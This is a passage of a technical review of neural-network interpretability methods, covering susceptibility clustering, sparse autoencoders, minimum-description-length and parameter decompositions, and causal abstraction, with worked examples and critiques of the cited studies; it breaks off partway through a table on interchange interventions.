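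The responses to induction patterns follow a similar course. They stay small until about step 2,000, grow slowly, and then rise rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among these inputs increases from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Most of the induction heads' development occurs in roughly the same period, according to Olsson and colleagues' test on attention.

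Since the text comes from the same datasets throughout, the change must come from the network. But a simple measure of how well the network predicts repeated text would also start low and rise during this period, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the change reflects a new mechanism or a new ability.

Wang and colleagues also found a structure in these maps that they had not been looking for, which they call the spacing fin. It contains spaces and newlines that follow other spaces and newlines, arranged roughly by how many came before, up to 665. They infer that the network has developed some way to count spacing tokens, perhaps spread across many heads, but they can't fully explain how. Their tokenizer has only 5,000 tokens and often treats spaces as separate tokens, which probably makes the fin more prominent than it would be in other models.

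In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tested whether the fin depends on training. They replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space, trained a new model, and measured its responses to the original text. The fin lost its orderly shape. Only the training had changed, not the inputs, so this is good evidence that the fin is a property of the network.

They also tried to create a new fin. They replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text, each with a run of up to 50 brackets. The model trained on this text developed a fin for brackets, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. This time they measured the responses on the altered text, so both the network and the inputs had changed.

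### What remains when the sampler ignores the loss

Susceptibilities are supposed to reveal structure because the local posterior follows the shape of the loss. Gordon and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole analysis with nβ set to zero, which removes the loss from the sampler. The nearby networks it draws then differ from Pythia-14M only by Gaussian noise.

| Measurement | Local posterior | Gaussian noise |
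|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average inputs per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of predicted tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

The entropy is zero when every input in a cluster has the same predicted token, so the noise produces clusters that depend more on that token. The noise also does not separate opening from closing quotation marks, while the local posterior does. The shape of the loss evidently contributes to the finer distinctions.

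Even so, noise alone yields more than half as many clusters, so many of the groups may be so easy to detect that almost any disturbance of the trained weights will reveal them. The comparison doesn't show how many would appear without training, because the noise is added to a trained network. A network with random weights would more directly test the objection that the clusters reflect only patterns in the data.

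### Agreement with sparse autoencoder features

The clusters would be less likely to be artifacts of the sampler or the clustering algorithm if a different method found the same groups. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M's activations. No such features were available for Pythia-14M.

They took up to 30 inputs from each cluster and ran Pythia-70M on the text around each one. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active at the predicted token in at least 80 per cent of cases. "Unusually active" meant roughly in the top tenth of that feature's activations within a window of about 60 tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. Nearly all of the matched features were unusually active on fewer than 5 per cent of inputs from other clusters. For example, one feature was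 active on 90 per cent of the inputs in the cluster of "True" and "False" answers and on 0.2 per cent of the others.

Gordon and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the match rate. Several features are usually active on any one input, but each input belongs to at most one cluster, and that cluster may reflect only one of the input's patterns. The comparison therefore cannot establish a one-to-one correspondence between clusters and features, and a cluster without a match is not necessarily spurious.

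The autoencoders have 32,768 features in each of three layers, and with so many, one could fit a cluster by chance. Both models were also trained on the Pile, so regularities in that text could produce the same clusters in each.

The comparison also uses Pythia-70M's activations after it has read the token, whereas a susceptibility concerns predicting that token from the text before it. A feature that means "the current token is a dollar sign" could match a cluster of dollar signs without helping to predict them. The agreement is good evidence that many clusters correspond to patterns another model represents, but weak evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

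### Why persistence in larger models fits both readings

Gordon and colleagues next tested whether the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M were also clusters in larger models. They computed new rows for the same inputs in five models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measured each cluster's conductance in the new graphs. The clusters had conductances well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups.

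This makes it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of one set of noisy measurements. But random groups are a weak baseline. A fairer one would be groups of inputs that share a predicted token, since those might cluster together in any model.

Both sides of the argument would also predict that the clusters persist across models. If the models learned similar mechanisms, inputs that use the same mechanism in one model should stay together in another. If the clusters mostly reflect the data, they should persist because every Pythia model learned from the same data, and the propensities in Gordon and colleagues' formula are identical for all six models.

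When they ran the clustering algorithm afresh on the larger models, it found fewer clusters.

| Model | nβ used in sampling | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 3 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 249 |

Nearly all of the new clusters had a recognisable theme, and most repeated patterns from Pythia-14M. If the number of clusters measured how much structure a model has, the larger models should have more of them, because they predict text better and presumably respond to more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest three reasons why the results don't fit this expectation: sampling becomes harder as the number of weights grows, distances become noisier when rows have more entries, and responses to more patterns blur the boundaries between groups. If any of these is right, the number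 of clusters cannot be used to compare models of different sizes.

### Using the response matrix to change a network

A description of a network's structure should help to predict what will change it. Wang and Murfet use the response matrix in this way. Write dh for a small change in the mix of training data and dμ for the resulting change in the average component losses. With components as rows and inputs as columns, the response matrix χ relates the two by

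dμ = χ dh,

apart from a constant factor. Someone who wants a particular dμ can solve this equation for dh. There are usually many solutions, because there are far more inputs than components, and Wang and Murfet take the smallest:

dh = χ† dμ.

χ† is the pseudoinverse, which reverses each pattern in the matrix separately. If a change of size 1 in the data along a pattern has an effect of size σ, then an effect of size 1 requires a change of size 1/σ. When σ is 0.1, the change must be ten times as large as when σ is 1. Since the equation holds only for small changes, patterns with a small σ are the hardest to control.

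They first applied this to the induction circuit. They scored the training inputs by the second principal component and multiplied the loss on those with strongly negative scores, mainly repeated sequences, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each weighting and tested them for induction heads with Olsson and colleagues' method, which does not use susceptibilities.

With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads appeared earlier and copied more strongly. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

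The experiment confirms that the second principal component links the right inputs to the right circuit. But removing repeated sequences from the loss also removes the training signal for copying. A simple rule that selected repeated pairs of tokens would probably have had much the same effect, without any measurement of the network. Setting the weight to 0 also had the side effect of changing the responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

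### Choosing between two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet's other experiment is more revealing because the training labels favour neither outcome. Small transformers learn to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set omits strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A network can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that only counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

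Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so singular learning theory predicts that learning will favour the solution with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. They measured the effect of 1,024 strings on the three models that scored highest on the omitted strings and the three that scored lowest, and two types of string stood out.

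*Almost nested* strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Giving these strings more weight was supposed to raise the coefficient of the nesting solution and so favour counting. *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and the closing brackets tend to come before the opening ones. Giving these more weight was supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting solution and so favour nesting.

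Wang and Murfet built a new training set around each type and trained 100 models on each of the three sets.

| Training set | Predicted shift | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and all 100 models trained with extra almost nested strings learned to count. The added strings can't have worked by contradicting one of the rules, since both rules reject all of them. Their effect must depend on how networks learn or carry out the two rules, and the susceptibilities helped identify which strings would have that effect.

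The explanation held up in only one of the two cases. Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients of 15 existing models on the new data. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the coefficient of nesting solutions and left that of counting solutions nearly unchanged. The almost equal strings were expected to raise the coefficient of counting solutions, but they lowered it for all the models, most of all for those that checked nesting. The models shifted towards nesting, but not for the expected reason. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change in the data was too large for a method based on small changes. In the first new training set, more than 36,000 of the 200,000 strings were different.

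The prediction also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning, which is still a hypothesis. The experiment identifies each rule by its behaviour, so two networks that both check nesting might check it in different ways. The experiment supports the claim that susceptibilities are sensitive to how a network solves a task, but it used a single coefficient for the whole network and did not involve clusters.

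### Automata that give the same answers in different ways

In September 2026, Snikkers and colleagues published a test on finite automata, machines whose mechanism is known exactly. Each automaton has a start state, an accepting state, a rejecting state and two spare states. Each string it reads consists only of A's and B's or only of 0's and 1's, and it must accept the string if it contains an A or a 0. They studied 38,019 automata that all classify a fixed set of test strings correctly.

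These automata give the same answers but use their spare states differently, so their outputs don't reveal the difference. In some, which Snikkers and colleagues call *path-separable*, all accepted strings pass through one group of states and all rejected strings through another, with only the start state in common. In others, accepted and rejected strings also share intermediate states.

Here they treated each component as a single rule, such as where to go after reading A in a certain state. They proved that if a machine is path-separable, the part of the response matrix that links accepted strings to rules for the rejecting states has rank at most two, and so does the part that links rejected strings to rules for the accepting states.

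The reason is simple. Let h be the probability of a wrong answer on an accepted string, and let H be the average of h² over all strings. For a component C, the susceptibility is

χ = −⟨φ_C (h² − H)⟩ + ⟨φ_C⟩⟨h² − H⟩.

Suppose C is a rule for a rejecting state. An accepted string never reaches that state, so misreading the rule cannot change the answer. Only C varies in the first average, so h is zero there, and the first term becomes ⟨φ_C H⟩, which is the same for every accepted string. The second term is the product of a number that depends only on the rule and a number that depends only on the string. This part of the matrix is therefore a sum of two rank-one matrices.

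Snikkers and colleagues then estimated the ranks by sampling, and the estimates agreed with the theorem. The converse also held throughout their set: a machine was path-separable whenever some division of the states gave two parts of rank at most two. They did not prove the converse in general.

The machines received the same strings and gave the same answers, so neither the data nor the behaviour can explain the differences between their response matrices. This is the clearest evidence that susceptibilities can reveal a mechanism, and it contradicts the general claim that they can only sort inputs by patterns in the data.

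It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models. The algebra would work for any network in which varying one component alone has no effect for certain inputs. But an attention head processes every token in every text, so varying it will almost always have some effect. A head also may not be a natural unit of the model's computation, as a rule is in an automaton.

### Symmetries and errors that second derivatives miss

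Snikkers and colleagues proved a second theorem, about symmetry. Exchanging A with 0 and B with 1 leaves the task unchanged. Some automata treat the two alphabets the same way, so exchanging the symbols throughout their rules, and perhaps the two spare states as well, gives back the same machine. The response matrix of such a machine has the same symmetry, meaning that the susceptibility of a rule to a string equals the susceptibility of the exchanged rule to the exchanged string.

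They checked this by plotting the response matrices of the 38,019 automata along two principal components. Exchanging the symbols reflects the plot across one axis, and exchanging both the symbols and the spare states reflects it across the other. Symmetric automata lie on the axes.

This theorem is less informative than the one about separate paths. It shows that susceptibilities preserve the symmetry, but any measurement that doesn't depend on the names of the symbols should change in the same way when someone exchanges them, so many cruder measurements would preserve it too.

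Sampling can provide information that the Hessian, the table of second derivatives describing how the loss curves, does not. Snikkers and colleagues construct a minimal example in which a susceptibility detects a kind of error that the Hessian cannot.

Such errors can arise when a machine recovers from misreading a rule once but gives the wrong answer if it misreads the rule twice. If the probability of a misreading is a, the probability of a wrong answer is about a², and the squared error is about a⁴. The second derivative of a⁴ is zero at a = 0, so the Hessian gives the same value as it would for a rule that has no effect on the answer. But the sampler also visits machines where a is greater than zero and the loss has begun to rise, so the susceptibility can be nonzero. This matters for neural networks because their losses also have directions in which the second derivative is zero.

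### Limits of sampling, cost and scale

All the results for transformers depend on a sampler whose accuracy is uncertain. It produces correlated samples, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of its settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. Gordon and colleagues used more than three times the nβ for their two largest models that they used for the others, so comparing the two groups changes the settings as well as the model. Ji, Wang and Sun found that the standard settings distort Pythia-1B, which suggests that the problem may be serious at this scale.

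The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Gordon and colleagues used 16 to 40 Nvidia H200 processors for up to five days on each model. Wang and Murfet compare the computation required for the 3-million-parameter transformer by counting forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one sample.

| Task | Forward passes | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 15 million | 1 |
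| Measuring the responses of one snapshot | 40 million | About 3 times |
| Scoring the data for the induction experiment | 7.7 billion | About 500 times |

Wang and Murfet expect measuring susceptibilities to take less compute, relative to training, for larger models. If developers choose the most compute-efficient amount of data, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to it. But larger models usually have more components. Wang and Murfet also propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities, so that researchers would have to measure fewer of them.

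The largest models in these studies have 1.4 billion parameters, and the experiments that go beyond description used much smaller ones. The tests on the induction circuit, the bracket rules and the automata relied on principal components, whole-network coefficients or the ranks of matrices, and none tested the 510 clusters directly. A researcher could test a cluster, such as the names in closing HTML tags, by altering the model components that respond most strongly to it and checking whether predictions get worse for those inputs but not for similar inputs outside the cluster.

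Murfet co-authored all five papers that report these tests, and most of the work took place at Timaeus. The papers share a sampler, a choice of observable and many conventions for preparing the data, so an error in any of these could affect several results at once. A replication by another group would be most useful if it used a different sampler, since agreement between the existing papers cannot rule out an error in the shared sampler.

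## Can structure be defined as the simplest set of parts?

Susceptibility clusters group inputs without dividing the network into parts. Someone who wants to find the parts that close HTML tags still has to search for them. Other researchers start by looking for parts of the network. A network can be divided in countless ways, so they need a rule for choosing one division. The usual rule defines a network's structure as the set of parts that gives the shortest description of it. The parts may be groups of neurons, directions in activation space or pieces of the weights.

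### Groups of neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in neighbouring layers has the absolute value of the weight that connects them. A good division has heavy edges inside the groups and light ones between them. They measured this by the normalised cut of the groups X₁ to X_k,

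n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i and vol(Xᵢ) is the total degree of its neurons. Each term is essentially the group's conductance. If two groups have total degrees of 14 and 10, and edges of total weight 2 connect them, the normalised cut is 2/14 + 2/10, or about 0.34.

Filan and colleagues normally divided each network into 12 groups, so the normalised cut could be at most 12. Untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that about 85 per cent of a typical group's connections led out of it. Training usually lowered the score. But a few large weights can make a graph easier to divide even if they are arranged randomly, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled copies.

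Small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, often divided more cleanly than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 copies. Small convolutional networks gave mixed results. One experiment tested whether the groups reflect separate computations. Networks had to add two digits shown side by side, so they could process each half of the image separately. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks divided more cleanly than networks that saw the same digit twice, but their normalised cuts themselves were no lower.

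This was early evidence that training arranges weights into loosely separate groups. The normalised cut has obvious faults as a definition of structure. It doesn't use the data, so it can't show what a group does. Like a susceptibility, it can change when someone rescales the weights without changing any output. It also requires each neuron to belong to exactly one group, even if the neuron has several unrelated functions.

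### More features than dimensions

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is one explanation for neurons that respond to several features. A space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and an attempt to read one feature will pick up part of another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this effect interference.

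Suppose a network represents five features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found such arrangements in small trained networks, but cautioned that they might be partly specific to the toy model. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so each has a component of 0.31 along the next. To read a feature, the network takes the component of the activation along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

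| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly but shrinks its value. When features 1 and 3 are both active, it misses them and detects feature 2, which is absent. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The ReLU also matters. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

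Every direction in the plane is less than 90 degrees from at least two of the arrows, so a neuron aligned with either axis would respond to more than one feature. Researchers now disagree about how much real language models depend on superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features this way, a researcher has to find the arrows from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to do so by rewriting each activation x as

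x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where the dᵢ are directions that it learns, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the strength of direction i. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many directions, and λ sets how large the penalty is. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

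The pentagon shows why describing activations with the arrows gives a lower penalty. For an activation of length 1 along the arrow at 72 degrees, the penalty is (0.31 + 0.95)λ, or 1.26λ, when it is written in terms of the horizontal and vertical axes, but λ when it is written in terms of its own arrow. Both descriptions are exact, so the choice between them depends on the penalty.

The method therefore assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the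 autoencoder had been trained only on text. Strengthening or weakening a feature often changed the model's output in the expected way. But about 65 per cent of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also say they lack a rigorous test of whether the features capture the model's computations.

The objective doesn't include what later layers do with an activation. A researcher at Goodfire complained that such methods reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and much less about the model's computations. Common quality measures may not detect the problem. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Features can also change between training runs, and larger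 dictionaries often split a broad feature into narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

### Counting bits instead of active features

Splitting happens partly because the penalty counts only the features in use. A dictionary with a separate entry for every text would need just one active feature each time, but it would explain nothing. The principle of minimum description length avoids this by counting all the bits needed to communicate a description, including those that say which entries are in use. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, estimate the cost of describing one activation as

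bits ≈ L₀ (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. They apply this to the language model GPT-2 with B = 7.

| Description of one activation | Bits |
|---|---|
| 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
| All 768 original coordinates | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

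Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying 7 by 1,999, whereas their formula adds them. With the correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. The comparison favours the autoencoder because it recovers only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact. However, the table leaves out the bits needed to communicate the dictionary, and the last row would need an astronomical number of them.

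They also work through a case with two yes-or-no features, A and B. An autoencoder can give each feature its own direction, or it can use three directions, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Describing a feature that is present with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Suppose A and B are each present 10 per cent of the time.

| How often both are present | Average active features, two directions | Average active features, three directions | Bits, two directions | Bits, three directions |
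|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly linked) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Minimising the number of active features always leads to three directions, but minimising the number of bits does so only when A and B occur together often enough that a separate direction for their combination shortens the description. On handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest description used features resembling pen strokes, while sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole memorised digits.

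Still, this is only the shortest description of the activations. A network might compute A and B separately even if they nearly always occur together in the data.

### Pieces of the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to the weights, since these carry out the computation. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the whole list of weights θ into a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. Each component is learned, unlike a subset of weights that the researcher picks, such as a head. The components must meet three conditions.

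1. They are faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights.
2. They are minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. They are simple, meaning that each has as low a rank as possible, summed over all the weight matrices.

A matrix of rank one reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction, so it is about the simplest operation a layer can perform. If naming a component takes log₂ C bits and each unit of rank takes α bits, the cost of one input is

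(number of active components) × log₂ C + α × (total rank of the active components).

This formula determines when two rank-one pieces belong to the same part. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, it gives the following values.

| Input | Two separate components | One merged component |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both pieces | 20 + 16 = 36 bits | 10 + 16 = 26 bits |
| Needs only one piece | 10 + 8 = 18 bits | 10 + 16 = 26 bits |

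Merging saves 10 bits in the first case and adds 8 in the second. It shortens the description if, among inputs that need at least one of the two pieces, more than 44 per cent need both. The threshold depends on α, which the researcher chooses. At α = 0, everything merges into a single component, the original network. As α grows, the components shrink to rank one.

Nobody can minimise this quantity directly, because ranks and counts change in discrete steps. Braun and colleagues instead use gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keep only the few that matter most, and train the components so that those few reproduce the network's output. Other penalties keep the sum of the components close to the network's original weights and keep the ranks low.

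Adding up to the right weights is a weaker condition than it seems. Someone could invent components that have nothing to do with the network, each able to do one task alone, and add a last component that makes up the difference. The sum would be correct, and each input would need only one component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use a stricter test that rules this out. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and train a second function to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Then they multiply the piece by

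m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 may end up at any strength. The output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. The invented components would fail, because switching some of them partly back on would disturb the output.

### What the toy models show

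Both methods succeed on the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, and an input with one active feature needs only that feature's column. Singular value decomposition could find at most two pieces, because the matrix has rank two. The attribution-based method found five pieces. Their directions matched the columns almost perfectly (an average cosine of 0.998), but their lengths were about 11 per cent too short. The stochastic method got the directions right to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1 per cent.

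A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, so it had to share neurons between functions. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. The attribution-based method also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 100 parts, but the stochastic method treated that matrix as a single block of rank 50.

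Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the single block is correct and attribute the other result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. But they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, and their own method also produces roughly 100 parts if the penalty on importance is too high. So even in a toy network, the parts can depend on how heavily the researcher penalizes using them.

### Decomposing a language model

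Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, tries random strengths for the unimportant pieces and adds an adversary that searches for the combination that does the most damage. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

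Allowing more pieces did not lead to splitting. The number in use (by a slightly different count) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the allowance varied from half to four times the original. For transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP layer, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the allowance.

Many pieces have recognisable roles that don't follow the boundaries between attention heads. In one layer, one query piece and one key piece direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Cancelling their interaction removes this attention from all the heads where it was strong or moderate. A response matrix with whole heads as columns could not represent such a part, so pieces found this way might make better columns.

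The decomposition is far from exact, however. Removing every piece of zero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The adversary causes much larger errors. The KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the original's is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal.

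Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. They tie each piece to a feature in the activations and train it to reproduce the output of its own matrix. To test whether the pieces make sense, they show a judge model four texts that activate a piece and one that belongs to another piece, and ask for the odd one out. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked correctly 62 per cent of the time for their pieces and 20 per cent for VPD's, which is no better than chance. But they leave out VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are therefore easier to label, but there is less reason to think the network would work the same way without the pieces it supposedly isn't using.

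### Parts that one can remove or edit

The best argument for defining structure by parts is that it yields testable predictions. Removing a part should change the output on inputs where that part is important and leave it unchanged on other inputs. Altering an important part should change the output in a predictable way.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)". They found a piece in the third of the four layers that was active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, and changed the direction it writes to so that it promoted the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit took no training examples, but a conventional small adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects. When trained on only 10 examples, the adjustment had fewer side effects than the edit in nearby text but more elsewhere.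 Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the task because the model had pieces devoted to it.

Removability also lets a researcher build up an explanation of the whole network a few texts at a time. Suppose one set of pieces is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second. If unused pieces do no harm, the two sets together will work for both texts.

Braun and colleagues think this could also settle what a feature is. They suggest defining it as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination.

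### Does the shortest description follow the computation?

The main objection is that a network may not work in the way that is shortest to describe. Training lowers the loss, but the result may be untidy. One commenter on the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that this problem could be avoided, because computations in transformers don't seem very sparse, but thought small transformers might still have sparse explanations. Someone replied in the LessWrong discussion that the method should be able to separate circuits as long as they aren't active on nearly all the data, but left open whether it can in practice.

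A short description can mislead, as a prediction about brackets shows. After "< u , v", the language model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that predict ">" correctly when every other piece is off, but the prediction fails completely when an adversary can switch the others back on. They also found a larger set of pieces, chosen with the adversary. In that set, the pieces that write the output of the second attention layer seemed dispensable as long as everything outside the set stayed off, but removing them from the real model cut the probability of ">" to 0.015.

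The reply is to choose the shortest decomposition only from those that survive such tests. This excludes the dictionary with an entry for every text and its equivalent in the weights. It is unclear how strict the test should be. A test that is too lenient admits false parts, but a perfectly strict one may reject good decompositions, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of pieces that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only that the parts survive the removals researchers are likely to make. That is sensible for engineering, but it makes the structure depend partly on what someone plans to do with it.

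They also concede that their measure of simplicity is "merely a proxy". It counts the weights used on an input, but the goal is to explain the computation, including how pieces interact at a nonlinear step such as a ReLU. Some of their pieces, despite being rank one, seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative.

Another problem with rank is that it depends on how many layers a computation is spread over. If one network performs a computation in a single layer and another performs the same computation over two, the second may count as more complex. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores such differences, and they speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient, the quantity on which susceptibilities are based, could provide one.

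## Can structure be defined as a match with a simpler algorithm?

After dividing a network into parts, a researcher still has to work out what procedure the parts carry out together. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the researcher instead starts by writing down a short algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and then tests whether the network works in the same way. The network has the algorithm's structure if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding state of the network.

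### The algorithm and the map

Geiger and colleagues describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the activations and the rules come from the weights. In the addition algorithm, the variables are the inputs a, b and c, the intermediate sum S = a + b, and the output S + c.

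An alignment connects the two models by assigning a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. It may ignore some neurons and translate many activations into the same value, so the algorithm can be much simpler than the network. For example, the program that checks for an even number of a's by flipping a switch is an abstraction of the one that counts them, if even counts translate into one position of the switch and odd counts into the other. The reverse is impossible, because a switch with two positions can't represent every count.

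An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the computation run. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the network that corresponds to an intervention i* on the algorithm,

translation of (network after i) = algorithm after i*.

### Swapping a state between two runs

A researcher usually doesn't know which activations would mean "S = 9", but can copy them from a run in which S should be 9. This is called an *interchange intervention*. The earlier paper *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains it with the addition example. Suppose we think a certain group of neurons holds a + b.

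1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). It outputs 15. Record the group's activations, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network outputs 12, the swap counts as a match. Neither run gave 12 by itself, so the network can't have copied an answer. But this pair of inputs doesn't show which two numbers the network adds first. Each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart, so swapping the sum of any two raises the output by 6. With a source of (2, 4, 7), the output would differ depending on which two numbers the network adds first.

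| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 7 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares competing algorithms for how GPT-2 small adds three numbers. At a given layer, the model might still hold the three numbers separately, might have added any one of the three pairs, or might have added all three numbers.

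*Interchange accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source. When the base and source are identical, the swap changes nothing, so the test only checks the network's ordinary answers and gives no evidence about its inner workings.

### Learning the map

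Swapping whole neurons fails if a network spreads each variable over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two binary numbers, x₁ and x₂, along axes tilted by 20 degrees. The network outputs 1 only if both numbers are 1. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Copying x₁ from the source should give (1, 1), so the network should output 1.

| State | Activations of the two neurons | Numbers they represent | Output |
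|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Source | 0.94, −0.34 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.56, 1.20 | 0 |
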